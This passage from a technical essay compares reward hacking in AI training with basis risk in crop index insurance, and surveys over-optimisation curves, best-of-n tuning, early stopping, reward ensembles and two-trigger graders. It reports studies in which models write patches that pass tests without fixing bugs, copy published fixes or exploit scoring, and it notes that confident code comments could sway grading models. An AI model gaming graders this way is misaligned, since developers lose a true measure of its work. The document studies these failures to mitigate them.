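Rajan also asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed and behaved differently from the official fix on 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, did so on an average of 57.8% with the same tests. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the model it is grading, whereas a rain gauge has the same basis risk whoever buys the insurance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that the worst outcomes of a fixed, flawed reward come from highly competent models rather than incompetent ones.

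Developers report the problem too. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on that model, coding agents in training repeatedly found the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. As with memorised fixes, the patch works, but the reward no longer encourages the model to repair bugs by itself.

Training on rewards may also make a model more inclined to look for such openings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reward training, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against pooling hacking rates from different tests.

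### When hacking does not appear

Models often leave an available loophole unused. Without the cheating examples, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained learned to tamper with the puzzle, and the other six got better at solving it. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever tampered even after seeing the examples. When the researchers removed the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed close to zero even though the loophole was open throughout, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, its best result in any condition they tried.

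A policy can only be rewarded for something it sometimes does. Wang, Hao and colleagues saw no hacking in only two settings, blessings in general instructions and the special format in health answers. They suspect that the policy produced these so rarely that it seldom received the bonus, and that longer training might have changed the result. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes something similar in already trained models playing a series of text games. Two of the five never used the available hack in this setting. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

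Some flawed tests do little measurable harm. Rajan cites an experiment on short programming exercises in which training with leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* that a low rate of hacking before training is not enough reason to go ahead with it. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and noted the step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point than policies that hacked less. The timing also depended on the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, with more attempts leading to hacking sooner. It varied even between runs with identical settings.

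The order of the problems also mattered, and going from easy to hard made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to a few smaller runs to search for a better order. With the order they found, and the same problems and loopholes, training lasted 96.6% longer before hacks made up half of the attempts.

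## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect reward

Deng and colleagues found a way of ordering problems that delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, so a developer still has to decide when to stop optimising. A farmer makes a similar decision when choosing how much index insurance to buy, because the insurance sometimes fails to pay out after a loss.

### How much index cover to buy

Clarke worked out how much cover a well-informed buyer should want. Suppose a farmer could lose $100 and buys full cover, which pays $100 whenever the index triggers. The index triggers 20% of the time, so the average payout is $20. The insurer charges 1.5 times that, or $30. In general,

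premium = chance of a payout × price multiple × share of the loss covered × loss

| | No cover | Full cover |
|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | $0 | −$30 |
| No loss, payout | $0 | +$70 |
| Loss, payout | −$100 | −$30 |
| Loss, no payout | −$100 | −$130 |

Index insurance makes the worst case worse, because a farmer who loses the crop and gets no payout has also lost the premium. Someone who cares only about the worst case should therefore not buy it at any price above zero.

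Most people are risk-averse, but not extremely so. They prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Clarke proves that the best amount of insurance for them falls as basis risk rises, if the chances of a loss and of a payout stay the same. When the price is above the average payout, the best amount first rises and then falls as people become more risk-averse, at least under the two standard models of risk aversion that Clarke examined. People who are indifferent to risk buy none because the insurance loses money on average. Extremely risk-averse people also buy none, because they could pay for it and still suffer a loss without a payout.

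The table applies Clarke's formula to a case where losses and payouts each happen one year in three, a third of losses go unpaid, and the price is 1.25 times the average payout.

| Risk aversion (coefficient × size of loss) | Best share of the loss to cover |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

No risk-averse person should buy the insurance if the premium is at least as large as the average payout after a loss. In the $100 example, the index would have to pay after more than 30% of losses for the insurance to be worth buying.

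Clarke tested this on maize insurance in an unnamed developing country, using 261 pairs of harvests and payouts. The average payout was 29.7% of the maximum, and after the worst harvests it was 52.0%. The second figure is 1.75 times the first, so no risk-averse farmer should pay more than 1.75 times the average payout. Clarke cites seven unsubsidised Indian products priced at 1.75 to 5.26 times the average payout, and suggests that farmers who refused such cover may have been right. The limit is uncertain because the 52.0% comes from only 13 harvests. Even if those harvests were independent, the standard error of that figure would be about 13 points, and a change of one standard error would move the limit to 1.3 or 2.2.

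### Optimisation strength in place of cover

Clarke wrote about insurance, so applying the results to AI is an inference. Optimisation strength corresponds to the amount of cover, since both determine how much depends on the index. The premium corresponds to the drawbacks of training, such as the computing time it takes and the damage it does to the model's existing skills. The analogy suggests that a developer should optimise less when the score is less accurate, and even less when the worst outcomes matter most.

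The comparison fails because training changes the probabilities of the four cases, whereas buying more cover does not. So a farmer can work out the effect of any amount of cover from one table of past losses and payouts, but a developer needs a new table after each stretch of training.

Best-of-n sampling is a method of optimisation that comes closer to insurance. The model writes n answers to a request, a reward model or grader scores them, and the developer uses the one with the highest score. Increasing n affects only the choice of answer, not the model, so the relationship between score and outcome among the model's answers stays the same.

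The invented grader from earlier shows the difference. Before training, 63% of outputs passed its tests, and 90.5% of those were good. If all the outputs answered the same request, picking a passing output from four attempts would give a good one 89% of the time. With more attempts, that figure would keep rising towards 90.5%. Training on the same tests ended at only 69%.

A score with many levels doesn't offer that protection. Bad outputs may be rare overall but common among the highest scores, so increasing n leads to more of them being selected.

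### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised against those. They measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward followed

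gain in true reward = d × (α − βd)

α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly the score's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats.

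| Attempts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Six attempts give about three quarters of the best possible gain, and 16 give 90%. On this curve, stopping somewhat early therefore gives up little of the gain and saves most of the computation.

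Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d × (α − β ln d), and used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same results, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

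Later papers have found over-optimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows best-of-n accuracy rising and then falling on school mathematics problems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation in models that control robots.

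Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

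Under their theory, the KL limit should increase with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means roughly ten times as many attempts. The rule doesn't give the starting limit, which depends on how well comparisons on one request carry over to others. The experiments covered only best-of-n and an idealised form of training that reweights existing answers.

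The decline in true quality is not inevitable. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ranked each model's answers by score and looked at how true quality changes with rank. More attempts can make best-of-n worse only if quality falls somewhere as rank rises, and for large n only the highest ranks matter. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on answers known to be correct or incorrect. Declines were rare, and all were in programming. However, each request had only 32 answers, so the test would have missed a decline that starts at 1,000 attempts.

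Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how a good reward model can still produce a decline. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at about

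n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the limit is 23 attempts, but it rises to 259 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change the limit by a factor of ten.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed HedgeTune, which calculates the best n from a sample of answers with both scores and true rewards. Its steps for best-of-n are:

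1. Replace each score with its rank, u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Estimate the true reward at each rank, r(u).
3. Calculate the average true reward for a given n. The chosen answer's rank has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the average is the integral of r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.
4. Find the n at which this average stops rising, by solving: integral of r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ = 0.
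5. Round n to a whole number.

In one example, the true reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, where u is an answer's percentile by reward-signal score, written as a fraction. The true reward peaks near the 92nd percentile and falls to almost zero at the very top. A random answer has an average true reward of 0.19. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 attempts raises the average to 0.68, but with 80 attempts it falls to 0.32.

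Best-of-n can only use whole numbers of attempts, and the ideal tilted policy is too expensive to sample from directly. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose Best-of-Poisson, which works as follows:

1. Choose a number μ above zero.
2. For each request, draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ. This distribution describes counts of independent random events.
3. Add one, so that there is always at least one attempt.
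4. Generate that many answers and use the one with the highest score.

The average number of attempts is μ + 1, and μ can take any positive value, so a developer can adjust the optimisation strength smoothly. When the scores are ranks, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal tilted policy to reach the same average score. HedgeTune can choose μ too.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Here a larger λ means stronger optimisation, unlike in the earlier tilting formula. If λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune measures the covariance between true reward and score rank among the answers to each request, and looks for the λ at which the average across requests has fallen to zero. This average is the numerator of the hedge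 ratio, so the developer stops raising λ when an extra point of score no longer brings any real improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after deliberately making the highest scores misleading. Even when only the top 5% were wrong, a well-chosen λ raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, from around 50 attempts onward. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. Tuning each of the three methods found the peak true reward where over-optimisation appeared, but when the score disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimise at all. Soft best-of-n was less successful in the robot study at 75 attempts, because no single λ was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

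HedgeTune requires true rewards for a sample of answers, and its formulas assume that no scores tie. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the average true reward can have at most one peak or trough as n changes is also too broad. Gui and colleagues prove that this holds if quality has only one peak across the ranks. Suppose instead that answers scoring between the 50th and 95th percentiles are good, nearly all higher-scoring answers are bad, and the top 0.01% are good again. The chance of choosing a good answer is 45% with one attempt, 75% with four, 2% with 100 and almost 100% with 100,000. An equation solver could return the trough instead of a peak. A developer can avoid this by calculating the average at every practical n and choosing the n with the highest average.

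Yano and colleagues offer a method that needs no true rewards. It fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. That assumption fails if the high-scoring answers are ones that exploit the reward model, which is the case where developers most need the method to work.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

Training changes the model's answers, so no single sample of them can show where the intended outcome will peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a stopping rule that works without judged outcomes if the developer knows a limit on how wrong the reward can be.

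A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its average reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The angle between the direction of the score being optimised and that of the true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving straight towards a higher score leaves the true reward unchanged. The developer has to supply an upper bound, θ, on this angle.

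Training at first moves straight in the score's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. But the frequencies have limits, since no action can happen less than 0% of the time. When training reaches such a limit, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The rule is to stop when

rise in score / distance moved < sin θ × length of the score's direction

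The sine comes from adding two angles. If training moves at an angle φ to the score's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. The step is certain to increase the true reward only if that sum is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. When the score vector has length 1, cos φ is the rise in score per unit of distance.

Suppose θ is 30°, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.5. The score rises by 1 per unit of distance at first, then by 0.6, and later by 0.4. Training should continue through the second stretch and stop before the third, where the rate falls below the threshold. If θ were 10°, the threshold would be about 0.17, and training could continue through the third stretch.

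If θ is correct, the rule prevents the true reward from falling during training. If the score also rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, which steepest ascent ensures, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. An overestimate of θ only makes training stop sooner, but an underestimate removes the guarantee.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of problem. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still rise. The rule is cautious in the same way as Clarke's buyer who cares only about the worst case, except that θ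 limits which cases count.

For a language model, the rule is more useful as an idea than as a procedure. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the frequencies from sampled behaviour may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. The angle θ is even harder to estimate, because it covers everything the policy could do, including exploits it rarely tries. An estimate based on a sample of the policy's current outputs could therefore be far too small.

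### Choosing a stopping point from judged outcomes

Most developers will have to find the peak by measuring it. A practical procedure, which combines these results with ordinary statistics, has six steps.

1. Set aside requests that neither the policy nor the reward model will train on, and divide them into a choosing half and a checking half.
2. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. For best-of-n, one pool of answers per request is enough, but it says nothing about an n larger than the pool.
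3. Have trusted judges mark outputs from every checkpoint on the same requests, without seeing the scores.
4. Stop the run after several consecutive falls in the judged outcome. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs in a simulation. If quality were flat and the errors independent, any four checkpoints would show three falls in a row about 4% of the time.
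5. Choose the earliest checkpoint that is not clearly worse than the best one.
6. Measure its quality again on the checking half. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average.

The table adds three invented checkpoints to the earlier example, with 500 judged outputs for each row. The forecast uses the original hedge ratio of 0.82.

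| Checkpoint | Outputs that pass | Forecast of good outputs | Good outputs found by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 77% |
| 4 | 93% | 85% | 69% |

Each judged figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the judges can't tell which of checkpoints 2 and 3 is better. The developer should choose checkpoint 2 because it has moved less from the starting model. At checkpoint 3, the judged figure is 4 points below the forecast, which may be an early sign of the fall that follows.

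Averages are a poor guide when much of the harm comes from rare cases. Suppose that 0.05% of outputs at checkpoint 1 and 0.25% at checkpoint 2 would delete a user's records, and that each of these does as much harm as 50 ordinary bad outputs. These deletions add the equivalent of 2.5 percentage points of bad outputs at checkpoint 1 and 12.5 at checkpoint 2. Checkpoint 2 has 6 points fewer bad outputs, but its deletions add 10 points more harm than checkpoint 1's, so checkpoint 1 is the better choice.

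A random sample of 500 outputs would probably contain none of these cases at checkpoint 1 and one or two at checkpoint 2. Even if a sample of 3,000 outputs contained none, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. The developer should therefore set a maximum acceptable rate in advance and reject any checkpoint whose upper confidence limit is above it.

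The developer should also spend extra judgements on requests where serious harm is possible and on the outputs with the highest scores. With 64 attempts, best-of-n chooses an answer from the top 1% almost half the time. A fault confined to the top 0.1% would affect 6% of the chosen answers, and with 1,000 attempts it would affect 63%. If the developer can't afford to judge these cases, it is safer to use an earlier checkpoint or fewer attempts, at least for requests where a mistake could do serious harm.

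## Changing the reward to shrink the gap

Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed score but doesn't fix the score. Besides splitting the reward by group or measuring later, a developer can borrow three methods from insurers: change how much reward a given reading earns, average several readings, or give the reward only when a second reading agrees with the first.

### A different payout for the same reading

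Maier and Scherer worked out the best payout for each reading of any given index. If overpayment and underpayment are equally bad, the best payout is the average loss among cases with that reading, because the average minimises the squared error. If one is worse, the best payout is a conditional expectile, which is the number that minimises the squared error among cases with that reading when errors in one direction count more.

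Suppose a grader gives the same score to a group of outputs, of which 80% are good (worth 1) and 20% are bad (worth 0). The grader can't tell them apart, so they must all get the same reward, r. If over-rewarding a bad output counts w times as much as under-rewarding a good one, the average penalty is

0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × w × r²

which is smallest when

r = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × w)

With equal weights, the reward is 0.80. If over-rewarding counts three times as much as under-rewarding, it falls to 0.57. Maier and Scherer's formula squares the weights, so the same ratio gives 0.31. They expect policyholders to mind underpayment more than overpayment. Over-rewarding a bad output is equivalent to underpaying a loss, so the same kind of error gets the heavier weight in both settings.

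The lower reward matters when the policy has a safer alternative. Suppose it can also write a date function that converts most formats and reports an error for the rest. The developer values this function at 0.7, and the grader always gives it that score. Training favours the gamble when its reward is 0.80, but lowering that reward to 0.57 makes training favour the safe function. A developer who cares only about average quality should keep the reward at 0.80, because the gamble is better on average.

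With a pass-or-fail grader, the change does much less. Before training, 90.5% of the outputs that passed the invented grader were good, as were 8.1% of those that failed. A weight of 3 turns these into rewards of 0.76 and 0.03. The difference between passing and failing shrinks only from 0.82 to 0.73, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty about 13% larger. Some training methods also divide the scores for each request by their standard deviation, which cancels the change completely.

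Adjusting the size of the reward is more useful when a grader is reliable for some requests and not for others. Maier and Scherer simulated 50 farms insured on their combined harvest. When the combined harvest was very low, the best payout rose much more for a central farm, whose yield followed the total closely, than for one at the edge. Similarly, if a grader is worse at law than at coding, a developer could make the reward for passing smaller in legal work, so that unreliable verdicts change the model less.

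Maier and Scherer suggest estimating the payouts by regressing past losses on the index, with different weights on the squared errors for overpayment and underpayment. A developer could fit the same kind of regression to audited outputs, but would have to refit it as the policy changes. After training, only 72% of the outputs that passed the invented grader were good, which lowers the right reward for a pass from 0.76 to 0.46.

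Capping the reward is a cruder change, but it can also protect against faults the audit missed. In the earlier example, a rare useless answer scored 5, and training with λ at 1/3 made it 97% of the output. If the developer had capped every score at 1, the most a useful answer was worth, the useless answer would have stayed at about 0.02%.

No reward function can distinguish between outputs that have the same reading. In the example with 80% good outputs, the mean squared error can't fall below 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whatever the reward. Reducing it further requires more information about each output.

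### Averaging several readings

One source of information is a second reward model, or a fifth. Suppose k rewards have errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The first term is the error the rewards share, which averaging does not reduce. The second is each reward's own error, which shrinks as k grows. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of σ².

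| Rewards averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five rewards reduce the variance only to 0.68, a smaller reduction than two independent rewards would achieve. Adding more rewards cannot bring it below 0.6.

Adding a poor reward can increase the error. If the first reward has error variance σ², the second has 4σ², and their errors correlate at 0.6, the plain average of the two has an error variance of 1.85σ², nearly double that of the first reward alone.

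Insurers use the same arithmetic when they hold many contracts. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of circular weather events and measured the mismatch between payouts and losses, with each contract's premium set to 1. The standard deviation of the mismatch was between 0.118 and 0.589 for single contracts but 0.041 for a pool of 100. The contracts were independent by design, so no storm hit two of them. With a correlation of 0.1 between contracts, the pool's standard deviation would be more than three times as high.

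A steadier total helps the insurer, but not the farmer who lost a crop and got no payout. To help that farmer, money has to move between policyholders. *Peer-to-Peer Basis Risk Management for Renewable Production Parametric Insurance* (Niakh, Bassière and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for solar farms, which lose money when they produce less electricity than forecast. An index contract first pays each farm its expected loss, given the weather at one reference site. The farms then pool the remaining gaps between loss and payout, and each takes a share of the total in proportion to how much its own gap varies. If all the gaps varied equally, each farm would end up with the average gap.

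In a test on 50 farms in southern Germany, using reconstructed forecasts and production, the insurance and the sharing together reduced the volatility of losses by 55%, but that figure doesn't show how much the sharing contributed. The sharing rule assumes that the leftover gaps are independent once the index is known, but unexpected cloud could cover several neighbouring farms at once.

AI developers can't copy the transfers, because one user's excellent contract clause doesn't compensate another for a bad one. They can instead average several rewards for the same output, which researchers call a reward ensemble.

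### Reward ensembles

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical case for ensembles of reward models drawn independently from the same process, such as repeated training runs. As the number of models n grows, a policy trained on their average approaches the quality of one trained on the process's long-run average reward. The difference in quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models.

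A large enough ensemble solves the problem if the average reward over many training runs equals the true reward. But if every run learns to overrate long answers, averaging more runs still produces a policy optimised for long answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept that unbiased reward models may be hard to build, since developers often start all ensemble members from the same base model. They ran no experiments on ensembles.

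Their guarantee also weakens quickly as optimisation gets stronger. For rewards between 0 and 1, it contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2/λ)/λ, which is 7.4 when λ is 1 and 109 when λ is 1/2. In the worst case, keeping the same guarantee when λ falls from 1 to 1/2 would require over 200 times as many reward models, though the number needed in practice may be far smaller.

In experiments, ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both for training policies and for choosing between finished answers. It compared ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, with ensembles whose members differed only in the random settings of the last stage. Both kinds generalised better than a single reward model, and those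 with separate pretraining did best. This fits the correlation formula, since models that diverge earlier should share fewer errors. The policies still found some kinds of hack that every member rewarded.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to train a model on evaluators' judgements instead of known correct answers. Training with a single evaluator had led to reward hacking, so the researchers tried an ensemble of several. The reward became smoother, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with one evaluator.

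Part of the explanation may be that training changes ρ. A policy gains little from an answer that fools one evaluator out of five and much more from one that fools all five. Training therefore favours outputs on which the evaluators make the same mistake, so measuring ρ on the starting policy's outputs probably underestimates its value for later outputs.

To estimate ρ, a developer should first subtract each evaluator's average error on a request. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the only shared errors a policy can still exploit after averaging across evaluators are those that differ between answers to the same request.

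Disagreement among the evaluators is a poor substitute for that calculation because it comes from their separate errors, which averaging already reduces. When they all overrate the same answer, they agree, and only a judgement from outside the ensemble can reveal the mistake.

### Two triggers for cotton in Mali

Averaging lets a high reading make up for a low one, whereas a contract with two triggers pays only if both readings meet a condition. *Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* (Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues, 2013) studied such a contract for cotton farmers in Mali.

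The problem was the size of the insured area. A draft contract used the average harvest of about ten village cooperatives. The farmers' leaders wanted an index for each village, because one village could have a terrible year while the average stayed near normal. But a village cooperative had only 20 to 30 members, many of them related, who could agree to neglect their cotton or under-report the harvest.

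The solution was to use both measures. In an example from the team's 2014 brief for the research group I4, a village gets a payout if its own harvest falls below 750 kg per hectare and the wider area's average falls below 900 kg. The village's harvest is an accurate measure but easy to manipulate, so the contract also uses the area average, which is rougher but hard for one village to change. This contract left 7% of bad village harvests without a payout, compared with 45% under a contract with the same premium that used only the area average.

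The improvement comes from adding a condition on the village's own harvest and then relaxing the condition on the area. The extra condition alone can't improve coverage, since a contract that requires two low readings pays less often than one that requires only one of them. *Group Insurance for Cotton Producers in Mali*, a set of slides by Bellemare, Carter and Guirkinger, shows this with another version. The contract on the area alone paid when the average fell below 750 kg, which covered 54% of bad village harvests. Adding a village trigger at 750 kg let the designers raise the area trigger to 1,000 kg without paying villages whose harvests were above their own trigger, and coverage rose to 98%. This version cost 70% more per hectare, so some of the improvement came from buying more insurance.

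The contract also looked good on past data from Burkina Faso. According to Chiu (2019), in *Agricultural Index Insurance for Development Impact*, an ordinary index would have paid nothing in 35% of severe-loss years and too little in another 35%. The two-trigger contract would have paid correctly 85% of the time. The test used 12 years of records from nearly 500 village groups, according to a UC Davis project summary (2017).

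The evidence from actual sales is more limited. Elabed and colleagues' simulations predicted demand about 40% higher than for an equally priced ordinary contract. In the first year, 58 cooperatives were offered the insurance and 16 bought it. According to I4, this was well below the prediction, even though some cooperatives had discounts of up to half the fair price. A military coup in March 2012 then cut the project short.

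### Two graders that must both pass

The AI version gives a reward only if an output passes the hidden tests and a reviewer accepts it. Here a reward corresponds to a payout, the reverse of the earlier table, because we are now asking who gains from manipulation. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, just as a village gains from a payout.

Suppose the developer adds a reviewer to the invented grader, with 600 good outputs and 400 bad ones. The reviewer alone would accept 20% of the bad outputs and refuse 10% of the good ones. The tests pass 15% of the bad ones, so it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 3% would get past both. That is right only if the two make their mistakes independently. If their mistakes have a correlation of c, and they accept shares a and b of the bad outputs, then

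share accepted by both = ab + c × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

A subtle bug can easily escape both a test writer and a reviewer. With a correlation of 0.49, the share that escapes both is 10%, more than three times the product of their separate miss rates. The table compares the two cases and adds a lenient reviewer who rejects only clear failures.

| | Tests alone | Strict reviewer, independent errors | Strict reviewer, shared errors | Lenient reviewer, shared errors |
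|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rewarded | 60 of 400 | 12 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 44 of 400 |
| Good outputs refused | 30 of 600 | 87 of 600 | 75 of 600 | 36 of 600 |
| Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Share of rewards that go to bad outputs | 9.5% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

A second trigger can only remove rewards, so it reduces false passes but adds false fails. With shared errors, the strict reviewer prevents 20 false passes but adds 45 false fails, and Youden's index is lower than with the tests alone. That may still be worthwhile if a false pass does ten times as much harm as a false fail. The lenient reviewer prevents nearly as many false passes and rejects only six more good outputs. This resembles the Malian design, which also set the second condition loosely.

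More graders make the calculation harder, because the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often they all fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* credits this point to Chen (2026). Suppose each of three graders passes 10% of bad outputs, and any two of them both pass 4%. All three could pass anywhere from 0% to 4%, so the developer has to count the bad outputs that all three pass.

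The Malian protection also depends on thirty farmers being unable to control the harvest of ten villages. AI graders often lack a similar safeguard, because the policy writes everything that both graders read. A confident comment claiming that the code handles every format might sway both judging models. A better second check uses something the policy can't write, such as the result of running the code on private data in a separate environment. It still won't catch a bug that the private data doesn't trigger.

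### Checklists

A checklist, or rubric, lists many items to judge an output by, and a judging model usually marks them one by one. How the developer combines the marks matters as much as the items.

If the reward is the average score across checklist items, success on easy items can hide a serious failure. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted items, one of which is that the code must not delete users' records. Code that deletes the records but passes everything else scores 0.9. Safe code that fails two minor style items scores 0.8, so training reinforces the dangerous version more strongly.

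Requiring every item to pass prevents this but denies the reward to many good outputs. If the judge wrongly fails a perfect output on each of ten items 5% of the time, independently, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of perfect outputs get the reward. A compromise is to require the few critical items and average the rest.

If one model marks all ten items on a checklist, the ten marks aren't independent. A judge that mistakes confidence for competence may make the same error on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and under the correlation formula, shared errors limit how much averaging can help. Checklists can also be hacked, since Wang, Hao and colleagues used a checklist-based reward in their experiments with planted faults. Those experiments don't show whether a checklist is easier or harder to exploit than a single overall score.

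### A family of requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) goes further and proposes a population of separate requirements, called proxies. Each proxy has its own measure of error, set of situations and limit on average error. The goal is a model that violates as few proxies as possible.

The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Most of the data comes from ordinary roads, so a model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where drivers steer on a wide road, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. The fix is to set separate requirements for ordinary driving and for collisions in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the limit for ordinary driving, improving further there adds no reward and can't make up for a collision.

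Because there are many requirements, the developer can keep some out of training and test the model on those. Passing them is evidence that the model has learned more than how to satisfy the measures it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to detect a model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of all requirements. If the developer tests 120 randomly drawn requirements, with 35 new examples of each, such a model has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The developer must choose the model before the test, and a model that only just meets its limits will probably fail at least one requirement by chance.

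For training, they propose a method called proxy-boosting:

1. Give every training requirement the same weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average error.
3. Measure that model's error on each requirement with new examples.
4. Increase the weight of requirements on which the model did badly relative to the limit, and reduce the others.
5. Repeat for many rounds, then handle each task with a model picked at random from all the rounds.

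They prove that this random mixture meets every training requirement, with high probability, if some single model can meet them all with room to spare and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result for its weights.

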